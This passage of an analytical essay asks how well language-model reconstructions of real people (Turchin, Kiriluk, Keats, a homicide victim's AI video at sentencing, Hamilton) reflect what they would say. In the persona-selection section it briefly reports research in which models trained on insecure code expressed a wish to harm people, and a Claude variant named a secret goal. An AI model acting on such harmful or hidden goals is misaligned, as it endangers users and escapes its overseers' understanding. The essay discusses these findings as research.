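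These corrections answer questions that the record had not addressed. In one conversation the model claimed that Turchin had been thinking about the risks of AI since the 1990s. He knew this was false, and once he writes that down, it becomes part of the record. Similarly, if the newspaper columnist who had supported every strike were still alive, he could tell us whether he supports the nurses. His answer would also help with other questions. If he opposed the nurses because patients might die, we could guess what he would say about a strike by ambulance crews.

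Correcting a model's mistakes is also an efficient way for a person to add to the record, because he can see what the model gets wrong about him. When writing a memoir, he has to guess what readers will get wrong.

However, a corrected model can look better than it is. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions as its subject would, and the subject corrects the other 40. If we ask the same 100 questions again, the model should get them all right by looking up the answers. If it gets 65 of 100 new questions right, it has improved at predicting him by 5 points, not 40. Only its first attempt at each question measures how well it handles questions that the record does not address.

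The subject is not a perfect judge either. When Turchin asked the model what he would say to readers of an internet forum, part of its answer surprised him, and he wasn't sure whether he would have said it. The model also traced his interest in transhumanism, the movement to extend human life and abilities through technology, to events in his kindergarten. He found this logical, although he had never thought of it. The explanation may reflect a real pattern in his life, or it may be a plausible invention that he accepted.

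Turchin also worries that long conversations with an imperfect copy of himself could change how he speaks and what he remembers. He and the model might then grow more alike partly because he had changed.

The model can also rate its own answers, but this helps little. Turchin's instructions tell it to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. They also call for answers with a credibility of 9 or 10, so a high rating may only show that the model is following the instructions.

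### A model of Igor Kiriluk

Igor Kiriluk, a Russian scientist and transhumanist, died suddenly in September 2022, aged 47. In early 2026 Turchin built a model of him with the help of Kiriluk's mother and friends. They collected about 2,000 pages of private communications and 1,300 pages of scientific publications. With his mother's memories and other material, the file came to about 4,000 pages. Kiriluk never kept a diary, so the file contains few of the thoughts he kept to himself.

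This model is much more elaborate than Turchin's model of himself. Each reply goes through about 25 steps, in which language models search the file, describe Kiriluk's state of mind and surroundings, and then plan, write and edit what he says. Several steps supply things that no record could contain. The simulated Kiriluk lives in an imaginary garden with a ginger cat, which his mother asked for. To make him less repetitive, the program also picks some of his bodily sensations and mental states at random from prepared lists. The lists may reflect what his friends and papers say about him, but a random draw determines whether he complains of a sore back on a given day.

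Turchin admits that the model forgets things, keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished PhD, and has to be corrected by hand every day. His evidence that it resembles Kiriluk is that a few close friends "feel him" in it. The closest of them, Sergey Kamenev, wrote that it conveys Kiriluk's "style, slang, and area of interests with high accuracy". Other people reacted badly, which Turchin attributes mostly to their religion or their beliefs about consciousness.

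Kamenev knew Kiriluk well, so his opinion is some evidence. But he praised the model's style and choice of subjects, not its opinions, and he knew he was talking to a model of his friend. The project's other figures, such as more than 740 conversations in the first 22 days, measure how much people used the model, not whether it was right.

Friends and relatives can still correct the model, and the program gives extra weight to what six trusted people tell it. They can reliably correct a date or the title of an article. But if they correct an opinion that Kiriluk never expressed to them, they are guessing his view, as surrogates do for an incapacitated patient, and the surrogates were wrong about a third of the time. After enough such corrections, the model might closely match his friends' idea of him, and they would find it more and more convincing.

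The model's own words also become part of its record, because after each conversation the program adds to a long-term memory that it consults before later replies. In 22 days this memory, all of it from after Kiriluk's death, grew to 1.8 megabytes, compared with 4.2 megabytes for the original file about him. If the model expresses a view on an event of 2025, it may repeat that view later because its earlier answer is stored in memory, so consistent answers would not be evidence that the view was Kiriluk's.

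Kiriluk cannot answer new questions, but his friends could test the model on ones he already answered. They could remove every message from his last year, rebuild the model without them or the memories it has since acquired, and ask it what he thought about the matters he discussed in those messages. Judges who had not seen the removed messages could answer the same questions, to show how many an informed stranger would get right. The test would measure how well the model predicts his opinions as well as his slang. It would not show what he would have thought about events after 2022.

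Turchin says that he has permission for the project from Kiriluk's mother, who holds the rights to his data, and "counterfactual permission" from Kiriluk, meaning that Kiriluk would probably have agreed. This second permission is a prediction about a question that Kiriluk's record does not address. His long involvement in transhumanism and the cryonic storage of his brain support the prediction. But someone could want doctors to revive him one day and still dislike the idea of a chatbot talking to his mother in his name. When Turchin asked the model of himself for consent to further experiments, it output a yes, and the living Turchin could confirm that he agreed. Before relying on the same output from the model of Kiriluk, we would have to know that it answers such questions as he would have.

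## How much of John Keats his surviving writings could carry

The English poet John Keats died in 1821, aged 25. In Dan Simmons's novel *Hyperion*, artificial intelligences recreate him from his writings. The blogger philosophybear, in *Project Hyperion Part I* (2026), asks how much of a person one could recover this way, and estimates that Keats's surviving writings total about 350,000 words. That is far less than the millions of words used to build the model of Dennett, but more than fifty times what a typical participant said in Park and colleagues' interviews.

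The information in Keats's surviving writings can be measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the American mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess English passages one letter at a time. In one passage, the guesser got 89 of 129 letters right at the first attempt. A letter that readers can guess carries little information, and Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries roughly one bit per letter. Teahan and Cleary, in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (1996), give his lower and upper bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits.

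An English word takes up about six characters, including the space and punctuation, so Keats's writings carry about 2 million bits:

350,000 words × 6 characters × 1 bit = 2.1 million bits

Shannon's bounds put the information in Keats's surviving writings at about 1.3 to 2.7 million bits. The blogger philosophybear gives a figure of more than 6 million, but that is the length of the text as currently encoded, and philosophybear accepts that we could compress it.

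*From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimates that English conversation carries about 13 bits a second. At that rate, the 2.1 million bits that Keats's surviving writings could carry equal about 45 hours of talk, a small part of the roughly 146,000 hours he was awake.

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult's memory holds about a billion bits of learned information. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains that Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and were later tested. To allow for lucky guesses, he often compared their scores with those of people who had never seen or heard the material. People retained about two bits per second, whatever the material. Keats lived only 25 years, but at two bits per waking second he would still have learned about a billion bits, without subtracting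 what he later forgot. His writings amount to about 0.2% of that. The estimate is rough, perhaps wrong by a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

By contrast, philosophybear guesses that a million bits would be enough to recreate someone, provided that no bit repeated another or recorded something we could work out from general knowledge of people. The bits would include memories the person often thinks about, but not moods that change from day to day.

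The blogger philosophybear doesn't defend the figure of a million, but does estimate how much of it memories would need. In a 2006 study, Dan McAdams and colleagues repeatedly asked people for ten important memories, and on average only 1.72 of the first ten were also in the last ten. Biologists use the same kind of overlap to estimate fish populations. If they mark 10 fish in a pond and later catch 10, of which 1.72 on average are marked, the pond holds about 58 fish (10 × 10 / 1.72). The same calculation gives about 58 important memories. To be safe, philosophybear allows for 500 at 200 bits each, or 100,000 bits in all. The larger number is sensible, because the fish method underestimates the total if some memories come to mind much more easily than others. But 200 bits is only about 33 words of English, which is enough for a diary entry about sitting up with a dying brother if the reader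 already knows what a sickroom is like.

### What the bits are about

Keats's writings carry about twice as many bits as philosophybear thinks we need, but most of those bits are not about Keats. Some reflect the rules of rhyme or the Greek myths he retold. Many of his letters pass on news of other people. Even when he described his own experience, he could be describing what it was like to be something else. Dappled Things' *John Keats and the times we're in* quotes a letter to his friend Benjamin Bailey in which he wrote of a sparrow at his window, "I take part in its existence".

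Other bits are about Keats but add little. If fifty letters show that he loved Shakespeare, the fifty-first hardly matters.

A text can also identify its author but reveal little else about him. Given new writing by one of 100,000 Reddit users, LUAR, a program that recognises authors by their style, ranks the right user among its top eight matches 65% of the time. But philosophybear points out that a fingerprint also identifies a person and reveals nothing about his character. Picking one person out of eight billion takes only 33 bits, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion.

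How much we can learn from a text also depends on what we already know. Shannon imagined deleting every letter that his guesser had got right. An identical twin of the guesser could restore those letters by making the same guesses. Similarly, someone who understood people extremely well might infer far more about Keats from the 2 million bits than we can.

### Starting from a typical person

Gwern Branwen makes the best case for optimism in *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* He cites an estimate that a computer model of all the connections in a brain would take up 8,000 terabytes, vastly more than anyone could write in a lifetime. But people are very alike, so if we already had a model of a typical brain, we would need to record only how Keats differed from it.

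Describing a person could take much less information if we start with what we know about other people. A whole genome fills at least a gigabyte, but if we already have a relative's genome, one method stores the differences in about 125 megabytes, and better methods might need only a few megabytes. Similarly, *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that knowing English takes about 12.5 million bits. That is six times as much as Keats's writings carry, but we could get nearly all of it from other English speakers.

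Almost any two human traits are also at least slightly correlated, so a few facts about someone can predict many others. Gwern cites twin studies in which genes account for about half of the variation in thousands of traits, and research that predicted personality from Facebook likes. He thinks a kilobyte of well-chosen measurements could predict many things about a person.

Much of what remains may be noise. People's answers to the same questions vary from day to day for no lasting reason, and Gwern doubts that such fluctuations are a meaningful part of who someone is. He has sometimes written a long reply to an old email or blog post, then found he had already written almost the same one. He also thinks that we can infer any important forgotten experience from its effects. If forgotten abuse by his parents left someone unable to form romantic relationships, the record will show that he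 had none, and a reconstruction can include the inability without the abuse.

Gwern is surely right that people are alike, but this helps least on the questions that divide them. Suppose we want to record someone's answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. If a share p of the population says yes to each, an efficient code needs this many bits per answer on average:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

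If 90% of people say yes to each question, each answer takes about 0.47 bits on average, so we need about 470 bits for all 1,000. If people are evenly divided on every question, we need the full 1,000 bits, and knowing how people typically answer doesn't reduce that number.

A short description is also useless if we can't find out what belongs in it. It takes one bit to record whether Keats thought that a certain friend had cheated him at cards. But if the suspicion never affected what he wrote, that bit isn't among the 2 million we have. philosophybear concedes that some psychological facts might leave no trace in someone's writing "even if you wrote a trillion words". The same is true of anything Keats would have done only in circumstances he never met. If we fill the gaps in the record by supposing that he was typical, we are making an assumption, as we do when we prefer simple rules.

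Many weak correlations can, in principle, add up to a strong prediction. If 300 traits each had a correlation of only 0.05 with some attitude, and none with one another, together they would account for 75% of the variation in it (300 × 0.05²). But traits that are correlated with everything are also correlated with one another, so each new one adds less. *Routes for breaching and protecting genetic privacy* (2013) gives an extreme example, in which learning someone's state adds nothing once we know their zip code.

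Correlations are a better guide to opinions than to memories, because a question of opinion often has only two or three likely answers, while a memory could be of almost anything. *PsychAdapter* describes a language model that takes personality trait scores and writes text typical of people with those scores. Given a high extraversion score, it writes about friends and social activities. It could no doubt produce a convincing memory of a party, but the score can't determine which party a particular person remembers, because thousands of people with the same score remember different ones.

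We can't ask Keats the same question twice, so it is also hard to tell noise from differences that we have failed to predict. Random events can also have lasting effects. As *From Family to Philosophy* recounts, Keats fell ill on a walking tour of Scotland in 1818, came home early and found that his brother Tom had tuberculosis. Nobody could have predicted from Keats's character that he would fall ill on the tour, but the weeks he then spent with Tom were among the most important of his life.

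The argument about forgotten causes works only if the differences between those causes don't affect future behaviour. One man may have had no romantic relationships because his parents abused him, another because he was shy, and a third because he spent his youth caring for his sick mother. All three might have the same record up to the age of 30 but react very differently if somebody then proposed to them.

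### Personality scores for 199 authors

philosophybear tried to predict personality from prose for 199 authors born between 1830 and 1880. Most had 12 books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and the experiment used 15 random passages from each book, or nearly 18,000 words per author. LUAR and a second program, which responds more to meaning than to style, turned the passages into lists of numbers.

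Because dead novelists cannot take a personality test, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 scored each author on six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. A statistical model then learnt to predict these scores from the prose of most of the authors, and philosophybear tested it on the rest.

In notes added after the study, philosophybear acknowledges that the correction for measurement error was faulty and that most of the corrected figures are substantially too high. With that correction, the predictions accounted for 68% of the variation in emotionality, equivalent to a correlation of 0.82. For the narrower traits that make up the six broad ones, the median was 42%. The same method accounted for only 37% of the variation in the authors' dates of birth.

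A more serious problem is that Claude's scores may reflect the authors' reputations rather than their personalities. The scores hardly changed when Claude rated the authors again, but a reputation can be just as stable as a personality. Claude has learnt from the authors' books and from biographers who had read them. If critics call a novelist sensitive because her novels are emotional, Claude may give her a high score for emotionality. A program that detects emotion in her prose will then predict that score correctly, even if she was cold to everyone she knew.

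This was philosophybear's main worry, and the blogger found some evidence for it. When Claude had to explain its scores, it referred to the books more often for emotionality than for honesty-humility. The prose then predicted almost a quarter less of the variation in emotionality, but just as much of the variation in honesty-humility. Perhaps explaining the scores led Claude to rely more on the authors' lives and less on the impression their books make. A fairer test would use the opinions of people who knew the authors but had never read their books, such as their servants.

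Studies of living people usually find much weaker links. According to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues found correlations between people's social media traces and their personality traits ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. A second meta-analysis found an average correlation of about 0.3.

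We can also express such correlations in bits. If the trait and the prediction both follow a bell curve, a correlation of r gives this much information:

bits = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.3 provides about 0.07 bits, and even one of 0.82 provides only about 0.8. Reading a few traits from Keats's letters would therefore supply very little of philosophybear's million bits, though the letters contain much besides his traits. As the honesty tests showed, even a perfectly accurate score for a trait is a weak guide to a single act.

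*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) supports the worry about reputations. The researchers gave two language models up to two years of Facebook posts by each of 1,214 Italians and asked the models to rate each person's personality. The two models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.83, but even their combined ratings correlated with the people's descriptions of themselves at only 0.18 to 0.31. The models may have shared stereotypes about, for example, how an extravert writes, or they may both have noticed something real, since people can be wrong about themselves.

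Keats's letters are much richer than most Facebook posts. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* notes that predictions from longer material, such as interview transcripts, have been more accurate. There was also far more text for each of the blogger's 199 authors than for the people in most of these studies, which may explain part of the difference in results.

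### Where Reddit users post

In another set of experiments, the blogger philosophybear tried to tell which of two Reddit forums people used, based only on the style of their posts elsewhere. Most comparisons involved about 300 people from each forum. Philosophybear also removed posts from political forums when comparing politics, and posts from forums about Australia when comparing the two cities.

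Each score below is the chance that the program would rate a random user of the first forum as more likely to use that forum than a random user of the second. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Forums | Score |
|---|---|
| Socialism and casual conversation | 0.88 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder and casual conversation | 0.85 |
| Kidney or bone marrow donation and casual conversation | 0.83 |
| Coffee and tea | 0.76 |
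| Obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression | 0.70 |
| People raised by narcissists and people getting things off their chest | 0.64 |
| Kidney donation and bone marrow donation | 0.57 |
| Sydney and Melbourne | 0.54 |

The program could often pick out users of a socialist forum from posts that had nothing to do with politics, but it may have been detecting differences in age, education and nationality between users of different forums. The score for coffee and tea makes this more likely, because a taste for coffee is a superficial fact about a person. Attempts to detect Reddit users' self-reported personality types gave weak results.

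The program could barely tell Sydney users from Melbourne users. So a fact about people, such as where they live, can affect their lives every day and still leave almost no trace in their writing style. A program that gave more weight to content might have done better, since people mention beaches and trams.

The scores would also be less useful if one group were much rarer than the other. Suppose 100 users out of 10,000 are socialists. A program with a score of 0.88 could typically flag 80 of them, but it would also flag 20% of everyone else, or 1,980 people. Only about 4% of the flagged users would be socialists, which is four times the base rate. That might be enough for an employer who wanted an excuse to reject the flagged users, but flagging would be a poor way to find out what any one of them believes.

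### Whether what matters most will show

"Keats's correlation" is philosophybear's name for the claim that the more something drives a person's behaviour, the easier it is to detect in their writing, and the more it matters to whether a reconstruction counts as that person. If so, a reconstruction can do without most of the facts that leave no trace. Philosophybear answers the objection that someone might think constantly about a thing and never express it by saying that if something is guiding you or eating away at you, you will show it.

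One reason to believe this is that lasting concerns have many chances to show. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), which tests ways of protecting people's privacy, points out that people rarely state sensitive facts about themselves. Instead, a fact such as a political leaning appears as a pattern across many small items, like likes and searches, so deleting one item may not hide it. The tests used invented people, but the point seems true of real people too.

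In October 1818, when his brother Tom was dying, Keats was reading *King Lear* and circled the words "poor Tom", according to The Keats Letters Project's *To Richard Woodhouse, 27 Oct 1818*. In the play, "poor Tom" is a mad beggar whom a nobleman pretends to be. If we didn't know about Keats's brother, we would probably take the circles for a note on Shakespeare. The circles show what mattered most to Keats, but we need other records to recognise it.

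Some people also have good reasons to hide what matters most to them, as the Muscovite who condemned Stalin's purges did. Hiding something may leave a trace, but the trace can be hard to interpret. A man who never mentions his father in a thousand letters may hate him, or miss him too much to write about him, or have promised his mother to keep quiet.

Readers also have to decide which writings show what a person was really like. *The Unwritten Late Life Poetry of John Keats* (The Kenyon Review, 2012) extrapolates the poems Keats might have written in old age from a single verse letter, which begins playfully and ends with a shark, a hawk and a robin killing their prey. The critic finds Keats more at ease there than anywhere else in his verse, and "not striking a pose". A reader who thought the odes were closer to the real Keats would imagine different late poems, even if both agreed about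 which subjects mattered to him.

Keats's letters are much better evidence of his lasting concerns than of what he would have done about them. We can be sure from the record that Keats loved his brother Tom. He had trained in medicine and given it up for poetry. If Tom had lived and needed money, Keats might have gone back to medicine to support him, or he might have kept writing and hoped that his next book would sell.

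## Dead people made to speak on matters their records do not cover

On 13 November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old US Army veteran, at a red light in Chandler, Arizona. A video played at the sentencing hearing on 1 May 2025 showed an AI likeness of Pelkey addressing Horcasitas in a voice close to Pelkey's own. According to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*, the likeness said, "In another life, we probably could have been friends," and said it believed in "forgiveness, and a God who forgives".

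Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had known him all his life, and she wrote the words for the computer imitation of his face and voice. Kim (2025), in *After an Arizona man was shot*, reports that Wales had kept a list for two years of everything she would say in court, but got stuck when she tried to write her statement. She kept hearing in her head what her brother would say. Tim Wales and Scott Yentzer produced the video, using photographs, videos and voice recordings from the family.

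She wrote the script to reflect that Pelkey was a forgiving person, according to The Copper Courier. The court also had other evidence of his character. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that nearly 50 people sent in written statements, ten spoke, and a slideshow showed him with his family and on a church trip. ABC15's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* adds that his brother read a statement Pelkey himself had written. But none of Pelkey's own writing could include his opinion of the man who killed him.

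Judge Todd Lang told the family he loved the video. He said he felt Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas reflects the character I heard about ...". He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year and a half more than the prosecutors requested.

Wales says she never scripted forgiveness of Horcasitas. At a Harvard event described by O’Grady (2026), in *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living*, she explained that she had left out anything she wasn't sure her brother would say. She didn't know whether he would have forgiven Horcasitas, so she included only his belief in forgiveness. For the same reason, she left out any request for a particular sentence for him.

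The judge inferred two things that the record left open. He took a general belief in forgiveness to mean that Wales's brother forgave one particular man, though many people who believe in forgiveness can't forgive the person who hurt them most. He also remarked that he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence" (Michigan Public, 2025). Wales had wanted the maximum herself but left that wish out of the words she gave her brother, so her caution sounded in court like mercy on his part.

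### What would make the speech accurate

Some lines in the script for Pelkey's likeness are easy to check. One is the claim that he had always believed in forgiveness, which could be checked by asking his friends and his church and by reading his own writings. It is harder to check whether he and Horcasitas could have been friends, though Horcasitas is still alive and could at least give his own view.

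It is much less clear what would make the speech an accurate account of Pelkey's view of his killing. One possible standard is what he would have said on 12 November 2021 if someone had told him what would happen the next day. Another is what he would have said if he had been badly wounded and recovered. These might differ, since a man who has spent a year in hospital may feel differently about the gunman from a healthy man imagining the shooting. The speech fits neither case, because its speaker knows he is dead and looks forward to seeing everyone "on the other side". There may be a fact about what Pelkey thinks now if his religious beliefs were true, but if they were false, nobody has ever been in the speaker's position.

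The first two questions might have answers. His sister would be a reasonable person to ask, but relatives who predict a patient's wishes are wrong about a third of the time, even when the patient is alive and the question is only about treatment. Wales was also angry and bitter about the case, and she told the Harvard audience that she had tried hard to keep those feelings out of his speech. That was conscientious, but leaving out her anger would make the speech more accurate only if he would not have been angry too.

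Prosecutors and the family's lawyer told the appeal court that the video accurately represented Pelkey's character. They may well have been right, but a speech can suit someone's character and still be one he would not have given, as the experts who chose the wrong answers about Dennett found. A forgiving, religious, good-humoured man could have given Horcasitas several different speeches, including at least one asking for the maximum sentence.

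### The appeal

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but threw out his sentence. His trial lawyer had not objected to the video, so the judges looked only for fundamental error, and they found it. They wrote that the video showed the victim's thoughts as "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, explains that the judges allowed the genuine footage of Pelkey but objected to the synthetic part because it presented Wales's statements as coming directly from Pelkey. Telling the court that it was AI did not fix this.

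*Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that Wales has said she is prepared to read the same script aloud herself at a new hearing. A guess about Pelkey could be acceptable from his sister but not from his likeness, even if every word is the same, because a judge who hears Wales say "he would have told you that he believed in forgiveness" knows whose opinion it is and can ask how she knows. Horcasitas's lawyer, Kristen Reller, argued that her client had no real chance to rebut the video, which did not disclose who had written it.

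Judge Lang knew that the words were the family's interpretation, because he told them that they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it". Yet in the same remarks he called Pelkey's forgiveness obvious. This is some evidence for the appeal court's view that a disclaimer isn't enough.

The video's effect on the sentence is less clear. If the judge had acted on the forgiveness he heard, he would presumably have been lenient, but he gave a longer sentence than prosecutors had requested. The appeal judges admitted that they could not tell exactly how he used the video. Perhaps it made Pelkey seem more alive and his death seem worse, which is close to what Wales intended. She told KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) that the family's job that day was "to humanize Chris". By the end of October prosecutors were appealing to the Arizona Supreme Court.

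### Twenty questions with no object

Wales knew where her evidence about her brother ended, and she did not go beyond it. Another family might give a dead man's messages to a language model and ask it to write the speech. O'Grady reports that start-ups already sell chatbots and avatars made from a dead person's photographs, emails and social media posts. Such a program will usually produce an answer on forgiveness too, unless its instructions or training prevent it.

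A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next, given the text so far. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step requires fixing in advance who is speaking. The messages of a cheerful, churchgoing veteran fit a man who would forgive his killer, but they also fit one who would forgive almost anything except his own killing.

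Suppose the model's probabilities give a 60% chance of a forgiving speech and a 40% chance of an unforgiving one. Suppose also that half of the forgiving speeches would open with "I hold no grudge", compared with 5% of the others, which take it back later. Once the program has printed that opening, the chance that the speech will be forgiving is:

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.94

The rest of the reply will then probably be forgiving too, and it will sound like a man who has made up his mind. But the messages supported a figure of only 60%, and the other 34 points came from a random choice of opening.

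In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds compare this with the game of twenty questions. Normally one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A language model can play the first part without choosing an object, because each answer only has to be consistent with the earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits its answers, but if we rerun that last step, it may name another that also fits.

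If there are 100,000 possible objects and each of ten answers rules out half of those remaining, about 98 are still possible.

When a family questions a model of a dead relative, the model gives answers that fit his record. The relative had definite opinions on many subjects, including some he never wrote about. If he never wrote down what he thought of his boss, for example, the model will still express an opinion that fits his emails, and it could be wrong. He never formed an opinion on some other subjects, such as his own killing, so there may be nothing for the model to get wrong.

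Many newer systems write private notes before they reply. One of these could write down "a teapot" at the start of the game and stick to it. Its answers would then be consistent, just as the Kiriluk model's memory lets it repeat its earlier opinions. But the program would still have chosen both the teapot and the opinion of the boss.

### How a few details select a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes how this works in commercial chatbots. On their account, a model that learns to predict a vast amount of human writing also learns to simulate the people and characters in it, which they call *personas*. Companies then train the model further on conversations between a user and an assistant. This training mainly selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, and users are mostly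 talking to that character. The researchers say that others had the idea first, and that they are unsure how completely it explains what chatbots do.

Some of the best evidence from Marks and colleagues comes from models that changed much more than their training seemed to call for. One model learnt to use archaic names for birds, and afterwards stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Marks and colleagues explain that a nineteenth-century character would use such names, so the training made the model answer more like someone living then.

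Biographers reason this way too, and it often works. Somebody who used those bird names in a letter probably did live in the nineteenth century. But a present-day birdwatcher who collects old books could have written the same letter, and a model built from it might wrongly attribute Victorian opinions to him on many subjects besides birds.

The character that an act suggests also depends on the reason for it. Researchers trained models to write code with security holes that the user had not asked for, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the users' requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Similarly, a letter in which a man flatters a politician he privately despised suggests one character if we think he wrote it freely, and another if we know that his employer told him to write it. A model given only the letter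 has to get that background from somewhere else.

When a question has no true answer, a model may give a stock one. Marks and colleagues also had a version of Claude continue a sentence in which the Assistant was about to name its secret goal. It continued with making paperclips, a stock example in stories and essays about dangerous AI. They find it extremely implausible that Claude's training had produced this goal. Someone who asks a model of his late father what his father secretly resented about the family may get a stock answer in the same way.

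The Assistant may also affect the characters that a chatbot plays. Its makers have trained it to be patient and kind, so it may make a dead man more forgiving than his letters suggest. This is a guess, but one could test it by building models of people known for holding grudges and checking whether the models are more forgiving than the people were. The effect could be hard to notice in a single case, because simulations tend to repeat themselves, as Park and colleagues' did. If a chatbot did the same, it might turn a 60% chance of forgiveness into a forgiving speech nearly every time, and the family could easily mistake the repetition for evidence that the chatbot is accurate.

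### A character with no person behind it

The Assistant is an extreme case, because there was never a real person to imitate. In 2021, Anthropic researchers prompted a language model to act as an assistant with fourteen sample conversations in which a character of that name was helpful. In a 2025 essay, *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this character was described in far too little detail. A model can predict what a doctor would say because it has learnt from the words of many doctors, but there was not yet any text written by such assistants. Models therefore had to fill in the character from other sources, including science fiction and, later, what people wrote about chatbots.

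One reply is that it hardly matters now how little the character was based on at first. Companies train their assistants intensively after the first stage, and this training may easily outweigh any slight tendency the model picked up from science fiction. If so, the fourteen conversations were only a starting point, and companies have long since filled in the character deliberately.

The reply is convincing for situations that the training covers. If a company rewards patient answers to confused customers for long enough, it will get an assistant that is patient with them. But several different characters could behave identically throughout the training and differ in situations it doesn't cover, just as plus and quus give the same answer to every sum that Anna did. The stories may still affect which of those characters the company gets.

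Filling gaps in the Assistant's character need not misrepresent anyone, because there was no earlier Assistant whose patience the company could get wrong. Similarly, there is no true number of children for Shakespeare's Lady Macbeth. A company can make its assistant forgiving by training it to forgive insults, but nobody can change whether Christopher Pelkey was forgiving by training a model of him to forgive Horcasitas.

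### Hamilton in the musical and in his account books

Even when a dead person's record addresses a subject, a language model may rely on a more popular portrayal of them. Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, died in 1804 and left many letters and official papers. Far more people know him from Lin-Manuel Miranda's 2015 musical, which presents him and his friends as "revolutionary manumission abolitionists". A 2026 talk argued that language models give Hamilton the musical's outlook, including on slavery.

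Historians find his record on slavery much more mixed. In 1779 he supported a plan to enlist enslaved men in the American army and free them, and he later joined a society in New York that campaigned for gradual emancipation. But he married into a slaveholding family, and his accounts record payments for enslaved people. He made some of these payments on behalf of relatives. Jessie Serfilippi argued in 2020 that others show he enslaved people himself. Ron Chernow, whose biography inspired the musical, objected that she had left out contrary evidence.

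A careful historian who had to speak as Hamilton would have to take a position on those entries or avoid the subject. A language model can fluently portray him as an abolitionist without doing either. It learns partly from how often things appear in its training text, and fans have probably quoted the songs far more often than historians have quoted the account books. Its answer would then be a fair summary of what people now say about Hamilton, presented as his own words.

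No musical had been written about Pelkey. For most private people, the nearest equivalent is a stereotype of people like them, such as the one Turchin blamed when the model of himself became too vulgar. A stereotype is harder for the family to spot than a musical because it is not a specific work they could recognise.

We could test how much the musical matters by comparing two models of Hamilton, one trained on modern text and one trained only on text from before 1804. If they disagreed about slavery, we would know that something written after his death had affected the answer. The model trained on older text would not be neutral either, since it would draw on what his contemporaries, several of whom hated him, said about him.

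### Scenes that a model invents

Some methods add to the record before using it. Yunfan Shao and colleagues built models of nine figures for *Character-LLM* (2023), including Beethoven, Cleopatra and, from fiction, Lord Voldemort. They wanted to train each model on the character's experiences, but a biographical profile mostly summarises a life and contains few scenes to act out.

They therefore had another language model invent the scenes. It went through the profile section by section and proposed events that were likely to have happened, each with a place and some background. It then expanded each proposal into a script with dialogue and the main character's private thoughts. For example, a single sentence about Beethoven's father teaching him music could become a scene in which the boy plays a wrong note, his father shouts at him, and he silently makes a vow. The researchers then fine-tuned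 a smaller model on these scripts.

The vow might be plausible, but no biographer found it. If a profile of 5,000 words were expanded into 500,000 words of scenes, at least 99% of the training text would be invented, and the finished model could not distinguish the vow from the sentence about the lessons. If someone asked it why Beethoven became a composer, its answer might include the vow.

The researchers tried to stop their characters from knowing too much by adding *protective scenes*, in which someone asks the character about things outside his or her world and the character is baffled. After this training, a simulated Beethoven should not be able to help with computer code. This is an improvement, and it works because Beethoven obviously knew nothing about computers. It doesn't help with questions that he would have understood but never answered, such as whether he would have forgiven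 a friend for a particular insult. The model has no protective scene for those questions, and the invented scripts make it easy to produce an answer.

To test the models, the researchers had ChatGPT interview them and rate the answers on qualities such as personality and memory. ChatGPT could catch an obvious mistake about Beethoven's life. But if it had learnt the same popular image of Beethoven as the model that wrote the scenes, it would tend to give high ratings to answers that matched that image, even if the real Beethoven would have answered differently.

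### Predicting what a character in a novel decides

Novels offer a better test because the text includes the character's next decision. Rui Xu and colleagues, in *Character is Destiny* (2024), gave language models the story up to an important decision and asked them to choose the character's decision from a list of options. The first version of their test contained 1,401 decisions from 395 books. The researchers used literary experts' character analyses to help find these decisions.

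The models did fairly well but had a lot of room for improvement. Xu and colleagues then raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points with a method that used a description of the character to find the most relevant earlier passages. Deng and colleagues had a similar result when they replaced a shopper's full survey with seven relevant answers. A few relevant passages can be more useful than the whole book for predicting one decision.

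Scores have since risen a great deal. *CoSER* (2025), by Xintao Wang and colleagues, introduced a model trained on the dialogue and thoughts of characters from 771 well-known books, which chose the right decision 93.47% of the time on Xu's test. That score may reflect recall rather than inference, because a model that has learnt from a famous novel, or from essays about it, may already contain the ending. Anyone who has read *Pride and Prejudice* can say whether Elizabeth Bennet accepts Mr Darcy's first proposal without inferring anything from her character.

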